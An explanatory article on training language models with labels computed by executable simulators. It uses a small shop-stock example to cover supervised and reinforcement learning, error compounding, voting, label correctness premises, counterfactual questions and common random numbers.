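# Training language models on labels computed by executable simulators: what the labels guarantee and what they cannot show

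## What a simulator-generated label is

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Much of its later training uses examples that consist of a passage, a question about it, and a target answer, called the label. People can write labels by hand, which is slow, or use another language model, which is fast but gets some labels wrong. Labels can also come from a simulator, a program that holds a state, updates it by fixed rules and can report facts about it. Because the simulator tracks everything that happens in its simulated world, it can calculate the answers to questions about that world for as many new examples as needed.

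These worlds are usually small, such as the stock of a warehouse or the running score of a football match. People wrote the simulators until recently, but since 2025 language models have often written them. This makes such worlds much easier to produce, and it means the labels may depend on code that no person has read closely.

### The parts, in one small shop

Suppose a simulator tracks the stock of a shop that sells a single product. The simulator's specification is the statement, usually written by a person, of what it is supposed to do. Here, the specification is that the day starts with 10 units in stock, a sale lowers the stock, a delivery raises it, a retraction cancels the entry it names, and a second copy of an entry changes nothing.

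The state is whatever the program has to store from one event to the next. The shop's state is the current stock plus a ledger of past entries. The program needs the ledger to look up the size of an earlier sale when cancelling it, and to detect a second copy of an event it has already booked. The update rule is the code that takes the current state and one event and returns the next state. It can also reject an event, such as a sale of 20 units from a stock of 12.

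The event history is the ordered list of events. The program generates it at random from a starting number called the random seed, choosing which events occur and in what quantities. The same seed always produces the same history, and a new seed normally produces a new one, so one short program can yield thousands of different examples.

Suppose one seed gives the five events below. Replay means running the history again from the start to recover the state.

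| Event | What happens | Effect under the rules | Stock afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | The shop opens | none | 10 |
| E1 | The shop sells 3 units | −3 | 7 |
| E2 | The shop receives 5 units | +5 | 12 |
| E3 | The shop retracts E1 | +3, because E1 no longer counts | 15 |
| E4 | The log repeats E2 | none, because E4 is a duplicate | 15 |
| E5 | The shop sells 4 units | −4 | 11 |

Replay ends at 11. Someone who misses the retraction gets 8, someone who counts the duplicate delivery gets 16, and someone who makes both mistakes gets 13.

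The language model in training does not see this table. It sees text, and the part of the program that turns states and events into text is the renderer. For this history the renderer might produce:

> A shop opens with 10 units in stock. Retracted entries and duplicate entries do not count.
> E1: The shop sold 3 units.
> E2: A delivery of 5 units arrived.
> E3: Correction: the shop retracts entry E1.
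> E4: A delivery of 5 units arrived (second copy of entry E2).
> E5: The shop sold 4 units.
> How many units are in stock now?

The label for this text is "11".

The remaining two parts are the question and the answer program. The answer program uses the final state to compute the answer to one question. For "How many units are in stock now?" it looks up the stock. For "Which sales and deliveries does the count leave out?" it goes through the ledger and returns E1 and E4. One history can therefore yield many examples with different labels.

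### The label as a formula

All of this fits into one line:

$$y = G(\mathrm{Replay}(e_1, \dots, e_T))$$

The events, in order, are $e_1$ to $e_T$, so $T = 5$ in the shop example. Replay starts from the opening state $s_0$ and applies the update rule $U$ once for each event, $s_t = U(s_{t-1}, e_t)$, until it reaches the final state $s_T$. The answer program for the question, $G$, returns the label $y$. For the shop's five events and the stock question, $y = 11$. The formula simplifies one in *EvolveScaler* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which also includes the random seed as an input to replay.

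The renderer produces the text from the events, and the answer program computes the label from the state those events produce, so the label does not depend on the text. If the renderer writes "customers bought 4 units" instead of "the shop sold 4 units", the model reads different text, but the label is still 11.

A computed label is a target answer that comes from running the program. It depends on the simulator semantics, which are the meanings the program's rules give to every event and question. In this shop, "retract" means "treat as if it never happened" because the update rule treats it that way. Another shop might record the retracted sale as a customer return, and its ledger would be different even where the stock counts matched.

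### How training uses the label

Supervised fine-tuning uses the label as the text to imitate. The training procedure shows the model the rendered text $x$, looks up the probability the model gives to the label, and adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ so that this probability rises. The quantity it drives down is the loss,

$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The loss is about 1.6 if the model gives "11" a probability of 0.2, and about 0.1 if it gives "11" a probability of 0.9. Any program that computes answers can supply labels for this procedure, even if it was built for something else. In *Continuous Learning from Executable Environments* (2026), a model writes small programs in Lua, a scripting language, and the ordinary Lua interpreter runs them. The model also tries to predict each program's output four times. Programs with at least one wrong prediction go into the training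 set, each paired with the interpreter's output.

Reinforcement learning uses the same label as an answer key. The model writes its own responses to the text, often with some working before the final answer, and a checking function compares that final answer with the label. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on the later training stages of a family of open models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this, while acknowledging that similar methods already existed. Its checking function is about as plain as one could be:

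$$v(x, \hat{y}) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if the answer in } \hat{y} \text{ is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's response and $\alpha$ a fixed amount, which the *Tulu 3* team set to 10. If the model answers the shop question four times and ends at 11, 8, 16 and 11, the rewards are 10, 0, 0 and 10. Training then makes responses like the rewarded ones more likely. The full objective also subtracts a penalty, $\beta$ times a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, so that the pursuit of reward does not wreck its other abilities.

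Fine-tuning needs one exact string as its label, while a checking function can accept any answer that means the same. The 50 generators in *Reasoning Core* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026) serve both purposes. When the answer is a set, the fine-tuning target lists its members in a fixed order, but the scorer ignores order. When the answer is a plan, the scorer executes it instead of comparing it word for word with the reference. In the shop example, the fine-tuning target would always be "E1, E4", but a sensible scorer would also give full marks to "E4, E1".

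Fine-tuning on the bare label also takes less compute per problem than reinforcement learning, because it needs only one target, whereas reinforcement learning needs the model to write out whole responses. The same compute budget can therefore cover many more distinct problems. Sileo and colleagues chose short answers over generated explanations partly for this reason. However, a model fine-tuned on "11" is trained on the result of the bookkeeping without any of the steps.

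### From hand-written worlds to model-written ones

The idea is at least a decade old. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) released bAbI, a set of twenty tasks generated by a simulation in the style of a text adventure game. Characters walk between rooms and pick up, drop or hand over objects. Constraints in the program keep the world coherent, so characters cannot drop objects they are not holding. If Joe goes to the playground and gets the football there, the program can answer "where is the football?" by checking the football's location in its state. A simple grammar turns commands into more natural sentences, replacing "get" with "picked up" or "grabbed". bAbI already has every part of the shop example, but in a tiny world with a vocabulary of 150 words and typically four characters, six places and three objects per task.

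A year later, Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) applied the same scheme to pictures in *CLEVR*. Their program places three to ten simple solids in a scene, draws an image of it, and keeps a structured list of every object's shape, size, colour, material and position. Each question is also a small program, which runs on this list to compute the answer. For "How many red things are there?", it selects the red objects and counts them. The team produced nearly a million questions from 90 families of question templates. People use words like "behind" in ways that depend on viewpoint and context, and the team found it hard to generate questions that respected this, so they used a geometric definition based on the direction of the camera. CLEVR's label for a "behind" question is correct by that definition, but it may differ from what a person would say about the picture.

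Both projects built their worlds mainly to test what learning systems could do, though both also provided training data. Once reinforcement learning with checkable answers became common, researchers wanted many generators. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 100, each with a matching checker, across algebra, logic, graph theory and games.

The larger change came when language models started to write the simulated environments. The technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an automatic agent, a language model that acts through software tools, that built 1,827 environments for reinforcement learning. In Song, Chang and colleagues' *EnvScaler* (2026), language models wrote 191 environments as Python programs for about one US dollar each. Each environment has its own state and rules, and the average number of tools is nearly 19. *K2-Horizon*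 (2026), the report on a family of six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a pipeline that turns technical documents into simulators. One agent designs the actions, observations and scoring rules, and another writes the code. The tasks that pass the pipeline's checks supply training data and automatic scores.

In EnvScaler's variation on this formula, the events in a history are the tool calls that the model in training makes, such as cancelling an order or sending a message. A set of check functions takes the place of a single right answer, and the reward is the share of them that return "true" for the final state. A language model wrote those check functions too. For its fine-tuning stage, EnvScaler uses records of a stronger model working through the tasks as targets, rather than computed labels. So knowing that a training set came out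 of a simulator is not enough to tell where its target answers came from.

In other projects, it is easier to distinguish writing the program from computing the answer. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a person specifies the state, actions and rules in plain language, and the system must write the update rule as code. The finished program then labels the examples an agent trains on. Coding agents helped build the data pipeline for *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict an environment's next state, but every reference answer came from executing the action in real software.

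### Three separate questions

Descriptions of simulator-labeled data often use words like "exact", "verified" and "ground truth", which can conflate three things that need separate evidence.

Anyone with the program, the seed and the event history can check that a label is the program's output by running replay again. For the shop, the rerun gives 11, which matches the stored label. Mismatches usually have mundane causes, such as a software library that changed between two runs. Sileo and colleagues guard against them by fixing the versions of the tools their generators call and by recording which samples each experiment used.

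The program itself may be wrong. Suppose a language model wrote the shop's code and left out the rule about duplicates. Every replay would then give 16. The label would accurately record the program's output, but training would push the model towards a number that contradicts the specification. Published collections contain broadly similar faults. When Sileo and colleagues audited the tasks of Stojanovski and colleagues, they confirmed material defects in 13 of 105, including a scorer that gave full credit to any non-blank answer.

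Even when the program and the trained model's answer are both correct, the model may not work as the program does. For example, a model might have learned to add the last delivery in the log to the opening stock and subtract the last sale. On the shop's history it computes 10 + 5 − 4 = 11, which matches the label, even though it leaves out the retraction and counts the duplicate as a real delivery. Deleting E3 from the history changes the correct answer to 8, but this model still outputs 11.

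## How computed labels differ from answers written by a model

Someone could give the shop's five log lines to a strong language model and ask how many units are in stock, instead of building a simulator. If the model writes "11" without running a program, that is a model-generated answer. As a training target, it is identical to the computed label. But the two sources make different kinds of errors, and this difference is visible only over many examples.

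A model that writes answers can make a different mistake each time it reads a log. It may overlook a retraction in one log and count a duplicate in the next. A simulator computes its labels without reading the log. Those labels go wrong when a rule in the code is wrong, or when the renderer prints a sale of 4 units as a sale of 5. Every example from that simulator is produced by the same faulty code.

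### Errors over long histories

Suppose a model handles each event correctly with probability $p$, and its mistakes are independent of one another. It gets all $n$ events right with probability $p^n$. A model that is right 99.9% of the time on single events gets through 1,200 events without a mistake about 30% of the time:

$$0.999^{1200} \approx 0.30$$

| Accuracy per event | 7 events | 100 events | 400 events | 1,200 events |
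|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 93% | 37% | 2% | under 0.001% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 67% | 30% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 89% |

To have a 99% chance of handling all 1,200 events correctly, the model could make only about one mistake per 120,000 events on average. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the same formula for length. A model with accuracy $p$ per step completes a task with probability $s$ up to about $\ln(s)/\ln(p)$ steps. For a 50% chance of success, the limit is about 693 events at 99.9% accuracy and 6,931 at 99.99%.

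The formula assumes that a single mistake makes the answer wrong, which is not true of some questions. A missed delivery of detergent does not affect a question about bottled water, and two mistakes can cancel out. The formula also assumes a constant error rate, which is often too optimistic. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to common words, then asked for a running sum as the words arrived one at a time. Almost all the models got the first step right, but without written working, even the best had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. When the researchers planted wrong sums in the conversation history, the models made more mistakes later on. Models that reasoned at length before answering were not affected in this way, and GPT-5 with reasoning carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

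The error rate also depends on the kind of event. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) ran a small model, with its reasoning mode off, through a ledger of 400 records. At each record the model had to raise a counter by one, add two numbers, and flag the record if it had appeared before. The model never got the counter wrong in 20 runs. Its chance of a first error in spotting duplicates was about 0.2% per record in the first half of the ledger and 1.1% in the second, and 19 of the 20 runs contained at least one such error. Part of the increase came from duplicates of records 150 or 300 places back, which could only occur late. The model also wrongly flagged 1 of 3,860 new records as a duplicate in the first half and 39 of 3,740 in the second. When Serval raised one of the model's counter values by ten, the counter was still ten too high about 20 records later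 in every run.

A correct program has none of these problems, because it applies the same update rule to event 1,200 as to event 1. But if the program has a bug, it is more likely to make an error on a longer history, as the model is. Suppose the shop's code mishandles retractions of retractions, which make up one event in 1,000. A history of 7 events has a 0.7% chance of containing one, and a history of 1,200 events has a 70% chance.

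### EvolveScaler

In September 2026, Zhao and colleagues at Renmin University of China and Tencent published EvolveScaler, a system for generating histories in which later records revise, cancel or duplicate earlier ones. It has 117 task types, including warehouse stock, court dockets, clinical trials and football commentary. More than twenty people wrote the task specifications. Each specification lists the entities, the kinds of event, the quantities to track, and the rules for which records count. It also gives the difficulty settings, the possible questions and how to compute their answers.

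A language model then writes a Python simulator from each specification. The code checks the specification's hard constraints. For example, a refund must refer to an earlier payment and cannot exceed what remains of it. After passing a set of acceptance tests, the simulator generates event histories and renders them as conversations in which each turn adds a batch of records but never shows the running totals. Each conversation ends with a question. Replaying the event history produces both the reference answer and a checklist of the separate facts a correct response must contain.

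One published example is a warehouse shift board with 14 records. According to its opening message, drills, retracted scans and old count drafts are invalid. The final question can be which records are invalid and how many units left the warehouse once those are excluded. The program replays the log, finds three invalid records and computes 60 + 75 − 15 + 55 = 175 units. A reader who counts the drill as a real shipment gets 255. The same log can also be used for a counterfactual question, such as how many units would have left without the night picking crew. The program then removes the crew's records, replays the rest and returns 55.

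Zhao and colleagues ran each simulator at five difficulty levels, from about 7 events per history to about 1,200. They generated 60 training examples per simulator at each level, about 35,100 in total, and kept another 585 for testing.

They tested 14 models, counting each reasoning setting of a model separately. Each model answered every question five times, and a response passed only if it satisfied the whole checklist. The median model's score fell as the histories got longer, from 71.2% on the shortest to 67.8%, 50.5%, 21.9% and finally 11.3% on the longest. The best score on the longest histories was 59.3%, from GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. If these models had written the labels for the longest histories, the median model would have got almost nine in ten wrong, and the best about four in ten.

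The fall in scores doesn't isolate the effect of compounding errors, because the harder levels also have more invalid records and mix entities together more. A constant error rate per event also doesn't fit the scores. If the shortest histories have roughly 7 events and the longest roughly 1,200, the median score on the shortest implies about 95% accuracy per event, while the score on the longest implies about 99.8%. Many failures on short histories must therefore have another cause, such as a ranking mistake or the omission of a required fact. When the team sorted failed responses by the first checklist item they missed, about half had combined the gains and losses wrongly.

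In the training experiment, an in-house model was trained further with reinforcement learning on EvolveScaler examples, then tested on eight outside benchmarks. None of the benchmark questions were in the training data.

| EvolveScaler training examples | Average score on the eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.17 |
| 200 | 35.60 |
| 2,000 | 37.45 |
| 6,000 | 38.42 |

With 6,000 examples, the model improved on all eight, by 1.85 to 9.50 points. Nearly half of the average gain came from the first 200 examples. With the total fixed at 6,000, a mixture of short, medium and long histories worked better than any one length alone.

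These results show that the training method as a whole helped, but not how much of the gain came from computing the labels, because the main experiments did not include a second model trained on the same conversations with model-written labels. Practice at following long, changing records might have helped even if some of the answers were wrong. The evaluation also still depends on a separate language model, gpt-oss-120b, which reads each response and decides whether it satisfies the checklist. This is much easier than answering the question because the model does not have to reconstruct the history, but it can misjudge a response.

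### Changing only the source of the label

Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, though they used code instead of event histories. Their training method requires labels for which functions in a program are correct. Normally they run each function against tests and record whether it passes. For the comparison, they gave GPT-5.4 mini the function and its tests and asked it to predict whether the function would pass.

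Across 88,469 functions, the model's labels matched the test results 73.2% of the time. It correctly labelled 94.1% of the functions that failed but only 52.2% of those that passed, so it rejected nearly half of the working code. The team then retrained a model on these predictions instead of the test results, keeping every other setting the same. Its score fell by a relative 25.8% on the hardest benchmark and 11.8% on another. The starting scores were only about 13%, so the larger fall is about three percentage points. The labelling model was also small. Still, the experiment isolates the effect of the labels' source, which EvolveScaler's does not.

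Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, varied the environment instead. They trained agents on the same tasks and tools, with the result of every action produced either by code and a database or by GPT-5. On a benchmark of tool use, an agent with 8 billion parameters scored 53.83 before training, 65.94 after training with the code and 52.53 after training with GPT-5's simulation. The gap was much smaller for a model with 14 billion parameters, which scored 70.18 with the code and 67.68 with GPT-5. These results are evidence that agents learn better in a consistent environment, but the experiment did not compare two sets of labels.

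### Random mistakes, repeated mistakes and voting

GPT-5.4 mini's mistakes leaned heavily in one direction, which matters for training. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) explains that random errors tend to cancel out over many training updates, while errors in the same direction add up. In one of its experiments, a language model graded 1,000 responses against lists of requirements, 16 times each. Only 24% of the responses received the same verdict on every requirement all 16 times. Training with this unreliable grader still worked well, which Li, Sun and Deng attribute to the randomness of its errors.

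In this respect, a flawed program is worse than a model that makes scattered errors at the same rate, because the program's wrong labels all reinforce the same mistake and no examples in the data contradict it.

Labeling errors are easier to fix when a program computes the labels. A single wrong label is enough to find the fault, because replaying the history one event at a time shows the stock jumping from 15 to 20 at E4, which leads to the missing rule. After the fix, rerunning the simulator corrects every label it has produced, which in EvolveScaler's case would be about 300 training examples. Correcting one label written by a model leaves the others unchanged. Someone can improve the prompt and have the model label everything again, but the new answers may contain new mistakes.

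A standard way to reduce errors in model-written labels is to ask the model the same question several times and keep the most common answer. If a model answers 11, 8, 11, 16 and 13, the vote gives 11. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a gain of 17.9 percentage points from this method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Voting works less well when the model keeps making the same mistake. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the case with only two possible answers, where the majority tends towards the wrong one whenever the model is right less than half the time. A vote of 101 independent attempts picks the correct answer about 98% of the time if the model is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if the model is right 40% of the time. With more than two possible answers, the correct one only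 has to be the most common.

Related errors also make extra votes less valuable. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses the formula

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 independent ones, and no number of attempts is worth more than 3.3.

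Combining answers from different models does not necessarily remove errors, because the models can make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Voting works better on a long history when the model votes on each event. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) used a similar method with MD5, an algorithm that computes a kind of digital fingerprint. A model had to carry the algorithm's state through 196 tool calls, each depending on earlier ones, and voting on the individual operations made the model reliable. In the 1,200-event example, three independent votes per event would raise the chance of a perfect run from 30% to over 99%. This would take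 3,600 model calls for one label and would not help with events the model consistently misunderstands.

### When a model writes and runs code

A model can also avoid bookkeeping mistakes by writing a short script for the question and running it. This arguably makes the model a source of computed labels too, since a language model also wrote the simulators in EvolveScaler. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, separates the model's role in writing the code from the code's role in determining what happens. On that view, a script's output is a computed result regardless of who wrote the script.

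A model that writes a script still has to read the events from the shop's log correctly. If it mistakes E4 for a new delivery and includes it in the script, Python will do the arithmetic correctly but return the wrong answer, 16. EvolveScaler's simulators start from the events, so no model has to extract them from a log.

A script for one question also gets less scrutiny than a simulator. People can test a simulator once and use it for hundreds of examples, but every new script needs its own check. The difference shrinks if the model writes one general script, tests it against a specification and runs it on data that is already structured, because the model has then built a simulator.

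### Correct labels and useful labels

A label can be correct without being the most useful one for training. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) studied this by fine-tuning small models to answer questions about a passage. They always trained on the correct final answer but varied the trace, the written record of the steps leading to it.

The questions in their main dataset ask what else was true at a certain time, such as where else a person worked while employed at a particular university. A set of rules produced a correct trace in two steps, naming the type of time relation and quoting the relevant fact. For comparison, the team made traces with the wrong relation and the wrong fact.

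| Training target | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.33% | 44.65% |
| Correct trace, then answer | 52.88% | 39.55% |
| Incorrect trace, then answer | 63.88% | 45.58% |

Both models did worst with the correct traces. The team also tried traces from DeepSeek R1, a much larger model that writes out long reasoning, and kept only those that ended in the right answer. R1's traces produced the best results in every model but one, while the rule-built traces did worse than even summaries of R1's reasoning. Human readers in the study, however, found the rule-built traces much easier to follow than R1's.

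The pattern did not hold everywhere. Correct traces gave the best results on real search queries. On bAbI, the simulated stories from 2015, both models did best with the answer alone. A larger Llama model scored 82.02% on the time questions with correct traces and 79.30% with incorrect ones, and it scored slightly higher than either with the answer alone.

Every training example in this study ended with the correct answer, so the study compared only the text before the answer and did not test whether wrong answers make better labels. R1's traces worked better than the two-step ones, but they were also far longer and written in a different style, and either difference could explain the result. Still, the results undermine the assumption that steps computed by a correct algorithm must be the best ones to train on.

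Li and colleagues offer a more general account of when generated data can help. Let $X$ be the structure of the task, $D$ the training data, $S$ a signal from outside the model, such as a test or a fixed grader, and $Z$ the trained model. Then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D) + I(X;S \mid D)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. The last term is what the outside signal adds to the data. If a model trains only on its own output, with no outside signal, this term is zero and the model cannot end up with more information about the task than it started with. In one of their examples, a grading model trained repeatedly on its own judgements became steadily harsher, until it rejected nearly everything.

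The formula sets an upper limit on improvement but does not guarantee any. It also does not imply that programs are better than models in general as a source of labels, since a stronger teacher model counts as an outside signal too. The formula does not fit simulator labels well, because the shop's text states the rules and lists every event. The answer "11" already follows from that text, so in the formula's terms the label adds nothing. In practice, the label can still help a model that has the information but makes mistakes when working through it.

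### What programs cannot label

A simulator can only answer questions that someone has turned into rules. It can find every refund above 100 dollars, but it cannot determine whether a complaint sounds angry or an apology is adequate unless its author has defined those things in code. It also cannot start from existing text. A real email thread comes without an event history, so someone has to read the thread first. A language model can attempt an answer in all these cases.

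The same difference exists between programmed environments and those simulated by a language model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses a language model to simulate things that are impractical to program, such as a search engine, but their behaviour is less predictable as a result. In their comparison of environment types, Song and colleagues rate model-simulated environments as easy to produce and modify, but inconsistent from one action to the next and hard to reproduce.

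Model-written labels can work better than human ones on questions of judgement. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) studied how to spot distorted patterns of thinking in text, where human labels are often inconsistent. In one setup, training on a language model's labels improved results by 33.1% over a baseline, compared with 16.1% for the human labels. Part of the advantage may be that consistent labels are easier to learn, whether or not they are right.

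Many tasks have parts that a program can check and parts that need judgement. Wang and colleagues compared three ways of deciding whether an agent had completed its task. The first used code to compare the database before and after the task, the second asked a language model to read the record of the agent's actions, and the third gave the model both that record and the results of the code's comparison. Code alone was not reliably better than the model alone, partly because it could wrongly fail an agent when the environment had malfunctioned. The combination came first or tied for first on every benchmark, at all three model sizes.

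## What "exact" guarantees and what it assumes

The shop's label, "11", is exact in a narrow sense. A program is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. If a deterministic program halts on an input, its label equals its output on that input:

$$y = P(x)$$

Here $P$ is the program and $x$ is everything that goes into it, including the random seed and the question.

Ordinary code can break both conditions. A program stuck in an endless loop never returns a label, and if the surrounding software stops it and stores a zero, that zero is not the program's output. Rounding can make a program non-deterministic. In standard computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 equals 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001 depending on which pair the computer adds first, so a program that splits a long sum among several processors may return slightly different totals on different runs.

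When both conditions are met, the guarantee holds without exception, however long the history. But it relates the label only to the program, because the equation has no term for the specification, the text the model reads, or any real shop.

### The premises behind a correct label

Claiming that "11" correctly answers the question in the text, or that a real shop would have 11 units on its shelves, requires further premises. Each can be false even when the program runs perfectly. The percentages in this table are invented for illustration.

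| Premise | How it could fail in the shop | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The program implements the specification | The code ignores the rule about duplicates | 2% |
| The text contains enough to fix the answer | The renderer leaves out the opening stock | 1% |
| The specification expresses what its author meant | The author had repeated log entries in mind, but the written rule also discards a second real delivery of the same size | 1% |
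| The specification fits the world | Real shops also lose stock to theft and breakage | 5% |

If a label is wrong about a real shop, at least one of these premises has failed. The chance of that is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, a result known as the union bound:

$$\Pr(F_1 \cup F_2 \cup F_3 \cup F_4) \le \Pr(F_1) + \Pr(F_2) + \Pr(F_3) + \Pr(F_4)$$

where $F_i$ means that the premise in row $i$ fails for a label picked at random. With the figures above, the total is at most 9%. The bound holds however the failures are related. If they are independent of one another, the chance of at least one is 8.8%. If the rarer failures only ever occur alongside the most common one, it is 5%.

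Perfect code would lower the bound only to 7%, because testing the code doesn't reduce the other rows. The mismatch with real shops matters only for applying the labels to real shops, so the bound is 4% for an invented shop whose text states its own rules.

When a premise fails, some of the labels that depend on it can still be correct. Code that ignores duplicates still computes the right stock for every history without one, so the share of wrong labels can be well below the bound. Errors also cluster by simulator, so an average error rate of 9% could mean that most simulators are almost always right and a few are often wrong.

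### Conventions missing from the text

Suppose the shop's log also names the person who made each sale, and Ann and Ben have each sold 7 units. The question is "Who sold the most?" and the label is "Ann". The specification may well contain a rule for ties, such as alphabetical order. Or the programmer may never have thought about ties and used Python's `max` function, which returns the first of several equal values. Either way, if the renderer does not print the rule, a reader has no reason to prefer "Ann" to "Ann and Ben". Over many examples, a model could learn to pick the name the program would pick, but the text would not explain that choice.

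EvolveScaler's conversations open with a message that states the task's rules for tracking and for which records count. Ties are still likely to cause problems. When Zhao and colleagues classified the failed responses of ten models, ranking or tie-breaking errors made up between 19% and 30% of each model's failures. The share was highest for GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, which also had the best overall score. The category does not separate the two kinds of error, so it does not show how many failures, if any, came from an unstated rule.

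One of their published examples has a different kind of gap. The log follows an editorial team's story pitches. One valid record adds a pitch to those waiting for material, and two later records report that material for other pitches is complete. The question asks for the "overall valid pending-material count", and the label is −1. A team cannot have −1 pitches waiting, though the label makes sense as a net change from a starting count. The example, at least in its abridged printed form, doesn't give that count. A reader who answered that the log lacks enough information would fail the checklist.

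A better way to find gaps like these is to check whether someone who has only the text reaches the same answer. A second program written from the same specification would not reveal them, because its author would also know the rules missing from the text. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to a benchmark of what-if questions about processes such as loan applications, pharmacy orders and factory production. For the loan and pharmacy questions, language-model agents working from the document alone matched 24 of 24 sampled reference answers. For the factory and computing questions, agents that wrote their own scheduling programs matched 20 of 20, and answers worked out by hand matched 16 of 16.

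These samples are small, so even a perfect score on 24 questions is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12% at the 95% confidence level. Versions of one model family, Claude, helped write the reference code, wrote an independent checker for it and built many of the programs under test. The team acknowledges that a misreading shared by all these versions would not show up.

### Removing an event from the past

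Even a text that lists every event and every rule can leave a question open. In the shop example, the number of units that would be in stock if delivery E2 had never been recorded depends on what happens to E4, the second copy of E2.

One program might remove E2 along with every entry that refers to it. E4 then disappears too, and the stock is 10 − 3 + 3 − 4 = 6. Another program might remove only E2 and replay the rest. When it reaches E4, it finds no earlier copy in the ledger and books the 5 units as a new delivery. The stock is then 10 − 3 + 3 + 5 − 4 = 11.

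Each label is exact under its own program's rules, but the programs interpret the question differently. If the question means that the delivery never took place, there would be nothing to copy, and 6 is right. If it means that the clerk forgot the first entry, the later one would be the only record of a real delivery, and 11 is right. Both programs return 11 on the original history, so no test on that history could tell them apart. The person writing the question has to specify which meaning is intended, for instance by asking what the stock would be "if the delivery had never arrived and neither entry existed".

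The counterfactual questions of Zhao and colleagues have a definite answer once someone has chosen which events to remove, but that choice determines what the question means. In their warehouse example, the 55 units are only what the log records for the other crews. If a real warehouse had no night crew, another crew would probably have picked some of the night crew's orders. The label correctly describes the log but would be a poor forecast of what the warehouse would ship.

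Removing an event can also make a later one impossible. Suppose the shop's last sale had been 12 units instead of 4. The stock of 15 covers that, but without the delivery and its copy the shop has only 10 units. A program that rejects oversized sales returns a final stock of 10, one that sells whatever is left returns 0, and one that never checks the stock returns −2. Rejection follows the shop's existing rule, but a real customer who wanted 12 units might have settled for 10.

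### Random events

Many simulators include chance. Suppose the shop's supplier turns up on any given day with probability 0.8. The label for "How likely is a delivery tomorrow?" is 0.8, which comes directly from the rule. The label for "Will a delivery arrive tomorrow?" depends on the seed, and is "yes" in about four runs out of five. Each of these yes-or-no labels is an exact record of one run, but if the log ends today, nobody can work out the answer from the text.

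Outcomes like these can still teach a model the probability, depending on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, if the model gives "yes" a probability of $q$, its average loss over many seeds is

$$-0.8 \log q - 0.2 \log (1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.8$. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers pushes the model elsewhere. A model that always answers "yes" is right 80% of the time, while one that answers "yes" on a random 80% of occasions is right only 68% of the time. The labels are the same in both cases, but one method teaches the odds and the other teaches the model to name the likeliest outcome.

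When no simple formula gives a probability, the program can estimate it by running many times. If the stock runs out in 200 of 1,000 runs, the label is 0.20. That is the exact fraction of those runs, but only an estimate of the probability, with a standard error of about 0.013.

What-if questions about a single run need more care. Suppose that in one run of a disease simulator, person 1 catches an infection and person 2 does not. Would person 2 still have avoided infection if person 1 had been vaccinated? To answer, the program must change the vaccination and keep all other randomness the same. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) explain in *Realizing Common Random Numbers* that reusing the same seed often fails to do this.

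A typical random number generator produces a fixed sequence for each seed, and every random decision in the program takes the next number. Suppose the sequence starts 0.30, 0.15, 0.60, and a person becomes infected when their number is below their risk. Person 1's risk is 0.5 without the vaccine and 0.2 with it. Person 2's risk is 0.4 either way. The program also draws an incubation period for anyone who becomes infected.

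| Random number | Without the vaccine | With the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Person 1 is infected | Person 1 is not infected |
| 0.15 | Sets person 1's incubation period | Person 2 is infected |
| 0.60 | Person 2 is not infected | Not used |

Vaccinating person 1 appears to infect person 2, although neither can affect the other in this model. The vaccinated run skipped person 1's incubation draw, so person 2 received a random number that the original run had used for something else.

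The remedy is to calculate each random number from the seed $s$ and a name for the event $e$:

$$U_e = g(s, \text{name of } e)$$

The number for "infection, person 2" is then the same in both runs, whatever happens to person 1. Matching random draws between runs in this way is called common random numbers, a technique that dates back to the 1950s. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, built it into Starsim, an open-source disease simulator. Each kind of decision has its own generator, which jumps to a new position at every time step, and each person has a fixed place in the list of numbers it produces. One extra birth could shift the places of everyone born later, so Starsim uses a parent's random draw to pick the baby's place. In some applications the method cut the number of runs needed for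 a given precision more than tenfold.

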